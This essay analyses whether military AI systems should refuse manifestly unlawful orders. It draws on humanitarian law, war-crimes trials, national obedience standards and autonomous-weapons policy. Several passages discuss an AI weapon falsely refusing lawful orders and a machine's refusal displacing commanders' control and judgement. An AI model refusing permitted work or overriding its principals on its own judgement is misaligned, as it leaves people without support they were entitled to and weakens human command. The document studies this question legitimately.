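# Whether a military AI system should refuse a manifestly unlawful order, and how to define one

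## Orders, the law of attack and military AI

A commander orders the software of an armed drone to strike a pickup truck that, according to intelligence reports, carries an enemy mortar. As the drone approaches, its camera shows three children beside the truck. Whether the software continues, stops or hands the decision to a person depends on a rule that somebody chose before takeoff.

The US *Manual for Courts-Martial* (2019) presumes that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and subordinates disobey it at their own peril. The presumption does not cover a "patently illegal order", such as one to commit a crime. Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) explains that soldiers must refuse such orders if they are manifestly unlawful, meaning that their illegality would be obvious to a person of ordinary understanding in the circumstances. Courts have had to work out this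 test case by case.

Armed forces now use AI to propose targets, plan strikes and, in some weapons, attack without further human action. Deciding whether such a system should follow the soldier's rule on unlawful orders, a stricter rule or no rule involves both law and engineering, starting with the law.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The lawfulness of most orders to attack depends on international humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in war. Much of this law is in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel are not parties to it, but customary law still binds them. A speaker at the Sanremo round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) said it is widely accepted that customary law requires certain precautions in attack, but noted disagreements about their exact scope and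 wording.

**Distinction** is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects (Articles 48 and 51). It permits shelling an enemy artillery battery, but not shelling a market because the townspeople sympathise with the enemy. These categories shift with events. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. A house becomes a military objective when its use contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. Combatants gain protection once they are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or shipwreck. A machine therefore cannot rely on a fixed list of shapes and uniforms. In case of doubt, the treaty requires the attacker to treat a person as a civilian. The Department of Defense's *Defense Department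 Updates Its Law of War Manual* describes a similar American duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

**Proportionality** applies once the target is legitimate. Article 51 bans an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A common example is levelling an occupied apartment block to kill one sniper on its roof. The treaty gives no ratio or table of values for this comparison, and lawyers and engineers dispute whether software could ever compute it. The test concerns the harm the attacker expected, so the actual outcome neither proves a breach nor excuses a reckless order.

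**Precautions** are the steps Article 57 requires before and during an attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and give effective warning where circumstances permit. If two objectives offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians less. A planner who knows that commuters use a bridge all day should destroy it at three in the morning if that would work just as well.

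In the truck example, the children's presence alone does not make the strike unlawful. If the truck carries a mortar, it is a military objective, the children are potential incidental casualties, and proportionality depends on the mortar's military importance and how likely the blast is to reach them. The duty to take precautions might settle the case sooner, since the attacker may lose nothing by waiting two minutes for the truck to drive on. If the truck belongs to a farmer with no part in the war, the attack fails the test of distinction. An order to kill the children themselves would be manifestly unlawful, and anyone could recognise this without legal advice. Most of the disagreement about machine refusal concerns orders that fall between that one and the order to strike a truck carrying a mortar.

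### Who makes these judgements

No single person makes all the decisions in an ordinary targeting process. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published military doctrines into four phases. Commanders set goals; staff identify targets, list them and match weapons to them; a unit carries out the mission; and analysts assess the result. The phases overlap, and later ones feed back into earlier ones.

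Article 57 divides its duties unevenly across this process. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must verify the target, choose the means and refrain from disproportionate attacks. In practice, these are the planning staff and the commander who approves the strike. Military lawyers advise them. Just Security's *Legal Foundations of Honorable Military Service*, written by former US judge advocates, describes their old job as advising on the limits of senior officers' authority, so the decision stays with the officer.

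The duty to cancel or suspend an attack arises when it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive, and the article does not specify to whom this must become apparent. *Precautions in attack*, the outline of the article in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), accordingly lists cancellation separately from the extra obligations of planners and deciders. The natural reading is that this duty applies to the pilot or gunner who sees something that the planners could not. In the opening case, the drone's camera replaces the pilot's view, and there may be no one watching the feed.

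### Decision aids and autonomous weapons

How much this matters depends on the kind of system. A decision aid is software that analyses data and recommends, plans or checks an action for a person to authorise. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

Blanchard and Bruun describe decision aids as tools that can filter information, forecast enemy movements or nominate targets, and that are already used, or soon will be, in every phase after goals are set. Autonomous weapons are used in the mission itself. They compare sensor data with target profiles that people programmed beforehand. This does not require AI, and some classifications of autonomous weapons include landmines. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack the civilian unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by a decision aid can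 kill someone only if a person believes it and acts on it.

The person who approves a target is the safeguard, but their check can be minimal. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, examines a report by +972 Magazine about Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. According to the magazine, the software rated most residents from 1 to 100 and proposed anyone above a set threshold as a militant, and the operator then checked only whether the person was male. Israel contests the account, and Wolf uses it as an illustration without vouching for it. If the account were accurate, Lavender would still count as a decision aid because a person approved each name, but the approval would have involved very little human judgement.

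Some equipment also changes category with its operating mode. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage each target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages targets without the operator. It therefore makes more sense to classify a system by its role in a given attack than to assign it permanently to one category.

### What counts as an order

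A soldier usually knows when he has received an order. Software receives instructions in several forms, some of which contain more of the information needed for a legal judgement than others.

An order to a decision aid built on a language model may be a prompt, such as an officer's question about which munition would destroy a certain building. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot for roughly this purpose. The officer may not say who lives in the building. If the system refuses, it withholds the answer, but the officer can still look it up elsewhere.

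A *tasking*, such as an instruction to find the members of an armed group in a district, is broader. In Wolf's breakdown of target verification, the software sorts individuals only after somebody has decided that members of the group are lawful targets as a class and has chosen the method of classification and the features that count as signs of membership. Any of these earlier choices can contain an unlawful element. For example, the threshold may be so low that the output includes large numbers of civilians, whose names look no different from the others.

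A *target list* contains even less explanation. It may hold names, coordinates or types of object that people have approved, but the planning program or weapon that gets the list does not receive their reasons. Software that finds a school on the list cannot determine from the entry alone whether an analyst made a mistake or saw rockets in the playground.

The *release command* comes last. It is the instruction to fire or, with an autonomous weapon, to activate. In the Patriot's manual mode, each engagement needs its own decision. An autonomous weapon may need only one activation for all the engagements that follow, because the human decides on types of target and the weapon applies that decision to particular objects. A commander who activates it orders attacks on whatever matches the profile within a certain area and time, so he may never have ordered an attack on a particular truck. His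 legal assessment also dates from before activation, and Blanchard and Bruun report the worry that a changing environment will make it obsolete while the weapon is still operating. An order can thus be lawful when the commander gives it but require cancellation ten minutes later because of data that only the weapon holds.

### A refusal without a refuser

The soldier's rule on unlawful orders cannot simply be applied to a machine, because it applies to someone whom a court can punish. In teaching material for armed forces, the ICRC tells soldiers that carrying out an illegal order makes them guilty of a war crime if they knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, the circumstances that made it unlawful. It adds that they cannot rely on the superior orders defence, the plea that they acted on a superior's order.

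These rules cannot apply to software, which has no legal duties to breach and cannot be guilty. Blanchard and Bruun write that states and individuals are responsible for legal determinations and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine, whether a decision aid or an autonomous weapon. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, likewise hold commanders responsible for verifying targets and weighing proportionality, whatever technology they use and however autonomous it is. Even *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they are unlawful in themselves, argues that distinction regulates the uses of weapons more than the weapons. This implies that the person who uses a weapon unlawfully is the one who breaks the law.

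For a machine, "refusal" means only that the system withholds an instructed action or output because a rule forbids it. People wrote that rule or trained the system to follow it, and a state chose to field the result. A weapon that will not fire outside a preset area already refuses, in a crude way, any order to attack beyond it. A missile that finds nothing matching its target profile is not refusing, because it is following its instructions. People may also keep an override, which is a human act that makes the system proceed after it has refused or stop when it would otherwise proceed.

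Refusal is a design choice, so the states that make that choice must answer for it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, and reviewers would naturally examine a refusal rule built into an autonomous weapon. Blanchard and Bruun find it much less clear that decision aids need such a review.

A soldier can be punished for disobeying a lawful order or for committing a crime. Requiring soldiers to refuse only *manifestly* unlawful orders is partly a matter of fairness, because it spares those who could not have known better. This reason does not apply to a targeting program, which cannot be punished. There may be other good reasons to set the machine's threshold just as high, such as discipline and predictability, but they would have to justify it without the fairness argument. "Obvious to a person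 of ordinary understanding" is also an odd specification for a system that has a thermal image and a probability score but no ordinary understanding.

### Two ways to be wrong

Wherever the designers set the threshold, the system will make two kinds of error. A false refusal is the refusal of a lawful order. For example, the drone refuses to strike the truck although the children were well outside the blast, and the mortar goes on to shell a village. A missed unlawful order is an unlawful order that the system carries out or assists, as when the drone destroys the truck although its images made clear that the civilian deaths would be excessive.

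Neither kind of refusal error is the same as a "false positive" in the targeting literature, where the system mistakes a civilian or other non-threat for a threat. A false positive can lead the system to miss an unlawful order, but it doesn't always. The law requires only what is feasible, so an attack that kills someone whose presence no reasonable check would have revealed may be lawful, even though the result is terrible. Errors of refusal therefore have to be judged by the information available at the time, which is harder than counting deaths afterwards.

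A military AI system can err by obeying an unlawful order or by refusing a lawful one. If designers make it refuse on weaker signs of illegality without improving its ability to recognise unlawful orders, it will obey fewer unlawful orders but refuse more lawful ones. Only better recognition reduces both errors. Which of three positions people find attractive depends partly on how they weigh a unit left without fire support against a family killed in its car.

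Under the first approach, only soldiers and commanders refuse orders, and the system carries out or assists the orders it receives. Under the second, a narrow rule, the system refuses only manifestly unlawful orders. Under the third, a broad rule, it tests each attack for distinction, proportionality and precautions, and refuses if any test fails.

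## What makes an order manifestly unlawful for a soldier

Most of the law on refusing orders comes from criminal trials of men who had killed helpless people and pleaded that a superior had ordered it. The judges had to decide afterwards whether the defendant should have known the order was unlawful, not draft a rule for troops to apply in the field. Each court described obvious unlawfulness in its own way.

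### The lifeboats and the curfew

Hendley's *The Llandovery Castle Massacre* (2024) recounts that the Canadian hospital ship Llandovery Castle was heading from Halifax to Liverpool on the evening of 27 June 1918. A German submarine under Helmut Patzig torpedoed the ship, and Patzig then ordered his men to fire on the lifeboats. A cable in the Press Association's *War Criminals* reported that 234 of the 258 people aboard died. German authorities could not find Patzig after the war, so they tried two of his lieutenants, Ludwig Dithmar and John Boldt, at Leipzig in 1921. "I obeyed my commander. His orders were law," Boldt said in his defence, according to Legion Magazine.

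German law gave him some support. Paragraph 47 of the Military Penal Code, which the ICRC casebook quotes, made the superior alone responsible unless the subordinate knew that the order broke the law. The prosecution therefore had to prove what the lieutenants knew, and the judges inferred it from how obvious the crime was. In a passage that the Nuernberg Military Tribunal later quoted against the Einsatzgruppen, the Nazi killing squads, the judges accepted that a subordinate need not question an order and may count on its legality. He loses that protection when the illegality is "universally known to everybody, including also the accused". The judges thought such cases rare, but they counted the killing of defenceless people in lifeboats among them. The lieutenants could not plead a mistake about the facts either, because the crew had stopped the boats and questioned the people in them.

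The court sentenced each man to four years in prison. According to The New York Times' *4 Years for Sinking a Hospital Ship* (1921), the court convicted them of manslaughter instead of murder because they had fired on the impulse of the moment. Both soon escaped with the help of former submarine officers.

The Leipzig court treated obviousness as evidence of what the defendants knew, but an Israeli military court later made it the test itself. On 29 October 1956, as war with Egypt began, the Israeli army moved the evening curfew earlier in Arab villages near the Jordanian border, while many villagers were at work and could not hear of the change. Border police at Kafr Qasim had orders to shoot anyone found outside, and they killed nearly fifty people coming home, including women and children. The court convicted eight of the policemen in 1958. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a warning flies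 like a black flag above a manifestly unlawful order. The breach had to strike the eye and revolt the heart, provided that the eye was not blind and the heart not corrupt. Illegality that only a legal expert could detect did not count.

The image spread well beyond the case. In Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, Langmack takes it from the District Court of Jerusalem's judgment against Adolf Eichmann, who organised Nazi deportations. Halevy was also one of the judges in that case.

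### Whose understanding counts

On 16 March 1968, Lieutenant William Calley led his platoon into the Vietnamese village of My Lai. Intelligence reports had predicted an enemy battalion and no civilians, but the platoon met no fire and found only unarmed people. The soldiers gathered the villagers into groups, and Calley and some of his men shot them, many in an irrigation ditch. A court-martial convicted Calley of murdering 22 people and of assaulting a child of about two with intent to murder. The ICRC's *United States, United States v. William L. Calley, Jr* reproduces the main opinion of the Court of Military Appeals, which upheld the conviction in 1973.

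Calley testified that his captain, Ernest Medina, had ordered the company to kill every living thing in the village. Medina denied it and said he had told the men to use common sense. The trial judge told the jury that a soldier is a reasoning agent, "obliged to respond, not as a machine, but as ...". He instructed them that any order to kill unresisting people in the soldiers' custody was illegal as a matter of law, but that it would still excuse Calley unless he knew it was unlawful or "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it in the circumstances.

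Calley's lawyers objected to the ordinary-man standard. They argued that a soldier of less than ordinary understanding could face a death sentence for disobeying in wartime and an equally serious punishment for obeying. They wanted the court to ask whether the illegality was obvious to a person of "the commonest understanding".

In *United States v. Calley*, the three appeal judges each gave a different answer. Judge Quinn thought the wording made no difference here, because even the most ignorant man in the army must be presumed to know that he could not kill these people. Judge Duncan, who concurred, rejected that presumption and left the question of knowledge to the jury. He admitted that any objective test can be unjust to the soldier with "the slowest wit and quickest obedience", but he saw no reason to discard the established one.

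Chief Judge Darden dissented. He would have required the jury to find that almost every member of the armed forces would have recognised the illegality immediately, and that this defendant should have done so given his age, rank, intelligence, experience and training. Darden pointed out that Calley's unit had taken sniper fire from behind after leaving villagers in its rear, and that faulty intelligence had apparently led Calley to think the people in the village were enemies or sympathisers. He thought the illegality might have been less clear in such conditions than it looks in hindsight.

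Darden is right that what seems obvious depends on what the soldier believes about the facts, but this does little to excuse Calley. Executing his victims would have been unlawful even if they had been captured enemies, and Calley admitted knowing that troops had to treat prisoners with respect. Private James Dursi refused to fire into the ditch, and Specialist Robert Maples would not hand over his machine gun. The illegality was therefore plain to at least two men below Calley in rank.

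The public reaction to Calley's guilty verdict was harder to reconcile with a test based on what ordinary people understand. In a Gallup poll, 79 per cent of respondents disapproved of the verdict and 9 per cent approved. Some may have disapproved because they thought Calley was taking the blame for his superiors, not because they thought the order was lawful. Even so, a court that appeals to ordinary understanding is describing what it thinks people ought to see, and a survey may not support that description.

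*R. v. Finta* (1994), a Supreme Court of Canada decision, exposed a similar weakness in tests based on conscience. Imre Finta was a captain of gendarmes in Szeged, Hungary, in 1944, when the authorities confined more than 8,000 Jews, took their valuables and deported them. A Canadian jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by four votes to three. Justice Peter Cory, writing for the majority, allowed soldiers and police to plead superior orders unless the order was manifestly unlawful, meaning that it offends the conscience of every reasonable, right-thinking person and is obviously and flagrantly wrong. Even a manifestly unlawful order could excuse a man if threats had left him no moral choice.

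The majority also thought the jury could consider the wartime press's support for the deportations when deciding what Finta might honestly have believed. A government that spends years teaching its police to despise a minority could thus weaken the conscience on which the test relies. But since 2000, a Canadian statute has barred defendants from basing a belief that an order was lawful on information that encouraged inhumane acts against the victims' group.

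Conscience and legal knowledge also lead to different judgments in less terrible cases. Shooting sleeping enemy soldiers may feel revolting, but the law permits it. Waving a white flag to lure them closer breaks an old rule of war, but some people would admire it as a clever trick.

### The international rule

After the Second World War, the Allies' charter for the Nuremberg tribunal abolished the defence of superior orders. A superior's order could reduce the punishment but not remove responsibility. The *Rome Statute* of 1998, which founded the International Criminal Court, partly restored the defence. Under Article 33, an order relieves a person of responsibility only if the person was legally obliged to obey it, the person did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

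Under the article, all orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are manifestly unlawful, so a defendant charged with either cannot argue that the illegality was hard to see. This rule does not cover war crimes, so a soldier who carries out a disproportionate attack can still try to use the defence.

Langmack explains the split as a diplomatic bargain. Some delegations wanted no defence for any international crime, while others, chiefly the United States, wanted one for soldiers who must act quickly and without all the facts. The first group prevailed on genocide and crimes against humanity, and the second on war crimes. Takemura's chapter in *Historical Origins of International Criminal Law* (2015) gives a more principled explanation, that the court deals only with the gravest crimes and the drafters could judge some of them obvious in advance. Langmack's account fits the text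 better, because one crime against humanity is severe deprivation of liberty in breach of fundamental rules of international law, which a guard at a detention camp might need a lawyer to recognise.

The court first interpreted Article 33 in its judgment against Al Hassan, a member of the armed group that had controlled Timbuktu. It held that an order to commit a war crime is always manifestly unlawful if the conduct is also a crime against humanity. It also limited the defence of superior orders to people who commit a crime themselves, not those who assist. Langmack criticises both rulings, the second with good reason. An officer in a distant command centre who arranges supplies for an attack probably knows less about its victims than the soldier who fires, yet only the soldier could use the defence.

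The duty to disobey also exists in customary law. Rule 154 of the ICRC's study of customary law states: "Every combatant has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order." Under Rule 155, obedience does not excuse a subordinate from punishment if they knew the act was unlawful, or should have known because it was manifestly so. Green (1993), in *The Defence of Superior Orders in the Modern Law of Armed Conflict*, had already described such a customary duty, which the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I do not mention. The US government disputed the ICRC study's methods in 2007, but these two rules were not among those it examined in detail.

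### When a soldier may refuse and when he must

Only lawful orders bind a soldier, so he commits no offence by refusing an order that turns out to be unlawful, even if its illegality was hard to see. People often talk as if he may refuse only a manifestly unlawful order, but "manifestly" belongs to the test for punishing obedience. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order is guilty only if he knew it was unlawful or if its illegality was manifest.

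Suppose a commander orders a gunner to shell a house containing two militants and an uncertain number of civilians, and the gunner refuses. If a court later finds that the expected civilian harm was excessive, he had no duty to obey. If it finds the attack proportionate, he has disobeyed a lawful order in combat. If he had fired and the attack had proved disproportionate, he would probably have had a defence, because an ordinary soldier at his gun could not have reliably weighed the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Some orders therefore fall between those he must obey and those he must refuse, and for these, obedience is safer for him than refusal, even when refusal is legally correct.

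If the gunner had seen the commander's own estimate of the dead and actually understood that the attack was unlawful, he could not defend himself by arguing that others would not have realized it.

The presumption that orders are lawful makes refusal even riskier. The US *Manual for Courts-Martial* already contained a similar presumption at the time of Calley's trial. When a soldier is prosecuted for disobeying an order, the prosecution doesn't have to begin by proving the order lawful, so the soldier has to challenge it. The military judge then decides whether it was lawful, as a question of law. TIME's *The Clamor Over Calley* reported that this defence rarely succeeded. The presumption also helps a soldier accused of obeying a criminal order, because he was entitled to assume at first that his superior was acting legally, but it no longer protects him once the illegality is manifest.

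States have declined to give stronger protection to soldiers who refuse unlawful orders. A draft provision of Additional Protocol I would have barred punishment for refusing an order if obeying it would be a grave breach, one of the most serious violations, but the provision did not win the two-thirds majority it needed.

### Nine national standards

To choose a standard for robots, Grimal and Pollard (2021), in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, compare the instructions of nine states and sort them into narrow, central and wide readings of the duty to disobey. The survey shows that states differ, but its labels need careful interpretation. "The case for testing every attack" discusses the test they propose.

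| State | Guidance to soldiers | Must the illegality be manifest? | Grimal and Pollard's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Obey only lawful orders; disobey an order to commit a crime | Not in this wording | Narrow |
| United Kingdom | Obey lawful commands; do not obey unlawful ones | No | Narrow |
| Philippines | Failure to carry out a lawful order brings discipline | Not stated | Narrow |
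| Australia | Ask about an ambiguous order; failing an answer, follow the law of armed conflict | Not in this wording | Central |
| France | Look to the customs of war, the law of armed conflict and treaties | Not stated | Central |
| Republic of the Congo | Do not carry out acts manifestly contrary to the customs of war and conventions | Yes | Central |
| Canada | Obey unless the order is manifestly unlawful, meaning that it shocks the conscience | Yes | Wide in the discussion, central in the chart |
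| Germany | An order may lack force if it violates human dignity, has no use for the service or asks too much of the soldier; never obey an order to commit a crime | No | Wide |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Nobody has to carry out a manifestly illegal order, including one that manifestly infringes rights, public freedoms or morality | Yes | Wide |

The British instruction forbids obedience to any unlawful command. Read literally, it covers more orders than Canada's, which requires refusal only when the illegality is manifest. Yet Grimal and Pollard classify the British instruction under the narrow reading and treat it as equivalent to manifest unlawfulness, apparently because they sort states by the grounds a soldier may consider. The American and British texts mention only law, while the German and Congolese ones add dignity or morality. This is a reasonable way to compare them,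 but it leaves out how obvious the illegality must be, which can vary regardless of how many grounds a state admits.

The survey also mixes permissions with duties. The constitution of the Democratic Republic of the Congo relieves people of the obligation to carry out a manifestly illegal order, which is weaker than requiring them to refuse. German law likewise lets a soldier decline an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose, but forbids him to obey one whose execution would be a crime. Grimal and Pollard present the German grounds as a single list of orders that soldiers should not execute. They also read the clause about what one can reasonably expect of a soldier as referring to the mission's chance of success, although it refers to the burden on the soldier.

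Instructions to troops do not always match the rule that a court will use to punish them. American soldiers are taught to disobey unlawful orders, while courts-martial judge obedience by the more lenient test that Calley's jury applied. Walker-Munro, in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, quotes a somewhat stricter Australian statute of 1982, which protects a person who obeyed an unlawful order only if he did not know, and "could not reasonably be expected to have known", that it was unlawful. He may be expected to know things that he would have learned by asking a question. Italian law uses the phrase "manifestly criminal", according to Sergio (2026), in *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders*. Taken literally, that phrase would exclude an order that is plainly unlawful but not criminal.

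Grimal and Pollard show how far national standards can differ by contrasting two officers who objected to the Iraq war. In 2006 First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy because he thought the war illegal. American courts treat an order to deploy as a political question outside their competence, so the court did not let him present that defence. His court-martial ended in a mistrial, and he later left the army with a discharge "other than honorable". A German major refused to work on a NATO information technology project that might have supported the same war. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him and described the obedience that German law expects as "thinking" obedience.

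The two cases ended very differently, but neither outcome depended on an order being manifestly unlawful. Both men objected to the war as a whole, whereas Rule 154 is chiefly about conduct within a war. The German court found the war's legality doubtful, but it acquitted the major because the constitution protects freedom of conscience, and it held that he could ask for other work. An officer whose conscience allowed it could have accepted the same assignment without committing a crime. The case is therefore weak evidence about which orders soldiers must refuse, although it is good evidence that Germany gives them more room to refuse.

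### Firing on the shipwrecked

The *Law of War Manual* of the US Department of Defense gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. In 1945 a British military court tried five members of a German submarine crew for firing at survivors of the Greek steamer Peleus, and convicted them all. According to the extract in the ICRC casebook, the defence argued that the crew had to remove the traces of the sinking to save the submarine, and several of the men pleaded superior orders. One of them, Lenz, had taken a machine gun from a sailor he thought unworthy of such an order and fired it himself.

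Rule 47 of the ICRC study protects people left defenceless by shipwreck, provided they abstain from hostile acts and do not try to escape. Even here, someone who wants to attack survivors can accept the rule but deny that these particular survivors meet its conditions.

American politicians had much the same argument in 2025. On 2 September, US forces struck a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was carrying drugs. The Washington Post reported in November that the first strike had left two men clinging to the wreckage and that a second strike killed them. Its sources also said that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had given a spoken order to kill everyone aboard, which he denied. The White House said that Admiral Frank Bradley had ordered the second strike and had acted lawfully.

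In December senior members of Congress watched the video in private. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, described two survivors trying to right a boat loaded with drugs so that they could stay in the fight. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, described two people in clear distress who had no means of moving. Cotton was in effect denying that the men were defenceless, not defending the killing of shipwrecked people. An order to kill the shipwrecked is the law's most settled example of a manifestly unlawful order, yet two people who had seen the same video disagreed about whether this was such a case.

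The legality of the whole campaign was also disputed. The administration claimed to be in an armed conflict with drug cartels, but many lawyers said no such conflict existed. If they were right, the crews were criminal suspects and the first strike was as unlawful as the second. A sailor at a weapons console can see whether a man in the water is helpless, but he is poorly placed to judge whether his country is legally at war. Watada's case suggests that a court-martial would not decide that question for him.

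A few days before the Post's report, six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds released a video addressed to service members. They said both that troops *can* refuse illegal orders and that they *must*, without distinguishing when each applies or naming any order. President Trump accused them of sedition. The Pentagon later tried to reduce the retirement rank of one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, but a federal judge blocked the move in February 2026 while Kelly's lawsuit continued. Kelly's side could argue that soldiers clearly have a duty to refuse some orders, while his critics could argue that it is dangerous to invite soldiers to guess which ones.

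Some scholars would apply the word "manifest" to much harder questions. Colangelo (2018), in the Harvard National Security Journal, argues that an order to use nuclear weapons near civilians may be manifestly illegal if conventional weapons could achieve the same or similar military objectives. The duty to limit civilian harm is well established, but to recognize a breach, the launch crew would need to know what other weapons were available and what they could do to the target. It is hard to call the order's illegality obvious when it depends on information the crew lacks.

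### Osiel's criticism

In *Obeying Orders* (1998), the legal scholar Mark Osiel objects that the rule tells soldiers to resolve every doubt in favour of obedience and excuses them unless the atrocity is flagrant. Many atrocities don't begin with a flagrant order. Superiors can hint at what they want, so a subordinate can claim that he understood something innocent. At My Lai, for example, Calley first told Private Paul Meadlo, who was guarding a group of villagers, "You know what to do", and walked away. Meadlo did not realise that he was supposed to kill them until Calley came back and asked why they were still alive.

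Osiel would excuse only reasonable mistakes about an order's legality. A soldier with time to ask whether an order is legal would then have a reason to ask, whereas under the manifest-illegality rule he can benefit from staying ignorant. Osiel also doubts that discipline requires stricter obedience. He argues that modern forces fight well because soldiers use their judgement and are loyal to their immediate comrades, and that unreflective obedience contributes much less.

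Darden had already given the main reply in his Calley dissent. He observed that courts use the reasonable-man standard elsewhere in military criminal law, but there it does not risk encouraging troops to weigh the legality of orders in combat. Courts applying a reasonableness test could also convict a soldier for simple negligence, after taking plenty of time to reconstruct a decision he made in seconds. Grimal and Pollard add that most soldiers are not lawyers, and doubt that the law should require them to fully assess the legality of each order.

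The reply is strongest for a rifleman under fire and much weaker for a staff officer who has a day to examine a target and can consult a legal adviser. Osiel's standard can allow for that difference, since what is reasonable depends on the time and help available. Its drawback is that a soldier cannot know in advance how much doubt a court will expect him to have felt. The Australian statute already uses similar language and has not abolished the duty to obey, although its wording alone does not show whether Australian soldiers ask more questions.

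## The case for leaving refusal to people

The law on manifestly unlawful orders assumes that a person receives the order, and an army that adopts AI can preserve that assumption by leaving refusal to its soldiers and commanders. Some defenders of this position argue that a commander has to be able to rely on a weapon, and others argue that a machine that enforces the law takes away a person's ability to follow it. Neither argument requires believing that machines are bad at law or that commanders are always good.

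### Weapons that a commander can rely on

Suppose engineers have to clear a path through a minefield while a drone keeps an enemy machine gun under fire. The commander sends them forward because he expects the drone to shoot. If its software misclassifies a figure near the gun as a civilian and stops firing, the engineers are stuck in the open, although nobody decided to leave them there. A human gunner might also stop, but he can usually explain why over the radio, and his commander may know him well enough to have predicted it. A refusal rule in software can fail because of the light or the camera angle, which is much harder to plan for.

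This objection is strongest against the broad rule, because that rule needs more interpretation. A drone that will not fire outside a marked area is easy to test and plan for, but one that stops whenever it calculates that civilian harm would be excessive may reach a different result when two people walk around a corner. A narrow rule should stop only attacks that no lawful plan contains, although it would also disrupt lawful plans if the software often mistook lawful attacks for crimes.

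Enemies could also exploit a refusal rule. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, imagines a ground robot that reports with 95 per cent confidence that an enemy truck is in front of it, when the enemy has only set up cardboard cut-outs of wheels. Similar decoys could make a system refuse to attack a real target. An enemy might put child-sized mannequins beside a gun or paint a red cross on an ammunition lorry. Human soldiers fall for such tricks too, and the law already forbids misuse of the red cross. But soldiers who discover a trick can warn others by radio, whereas every drone with the same software may be fooled by the same trick until somebody changes the software.

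### Directive 3000.09 and the talks in Geneva

American policy is close to the view that only people should refuse. The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. Its definition of an autonomous weapon, which Devitt quotes, includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, but that can attack without the operator's input. Developers must test such weapons in realistic conditions, and senior officials must review most new types before development and again before fielding. The people who authorise or operate them must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a state's directives on when its forces may use force.

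The directive even requires a kind of refusal. A weapon must complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. But this requirement is meant to keep the weapon within those intentions, so it doesn't require the weapon to hold its fire when the commander intends to hit an unlawful target.

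International negotiators have not agreed on anything as detailed. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Their non-binding guiding principles of 2019, quoted in *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025), call for operating these weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control".

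The parties met again in Geneva from 16 November 2026. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. The conference ended early on 21 November without settling that question, but gave the experts two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reported that around 100 countries favoured binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. The treaty's parties decide by consensus, so a single opponent can block a new protocol.

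The ICRC regretted that the conference had not opened negotiations on a binding instrument. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. Its president told the UN Security Council a few days later that no weapon should put hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

These commitments and proposals do not rule out machine refusal. Their main concern is that a machine might kill someone whom no person chose to attack, which a machine does not do by refusing to fire. Refusal conflicts with human control only if control includes the power to make a weapon fire, which is a much broader reading. The ICRC's concern about predictability is harder to dismiss, because a commander whose drone unexpectedly refuses may call in artillery instead, which could kill more civilians than the drone would have.

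### Stopped by a machine

In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) raises an objection that applies even when the machine is right to refuse. He starts with kinds of refusal that few people mind. A chatbot will not explain how to make mustard gas, and campaigners who ask for fail-safes in weapons have, perhaps unwittingly, endorsed machine refusal. Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, which suggests it would object less if they could.

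Holland Michel argues that a commander complies with the law only if he follows it deliberately. Suppose a commander orders an attack that would kill a crowd of civilians, and the weapon does not fire. The civilians survive, but not because he chose to spare them. Holland Michel concludes that the commander has neither complied nor failed to comply, and has done "some third thing". He thinks the problem grows as designers tie refusals more explicitly to legal rules, because the machine then takes over more of the commander's capacity to follow those rules himself. Accepted standards for using autonomous weapons lawfully assume that people have this capacity, so a machine that is better at refusing could make the standards harder to meet.

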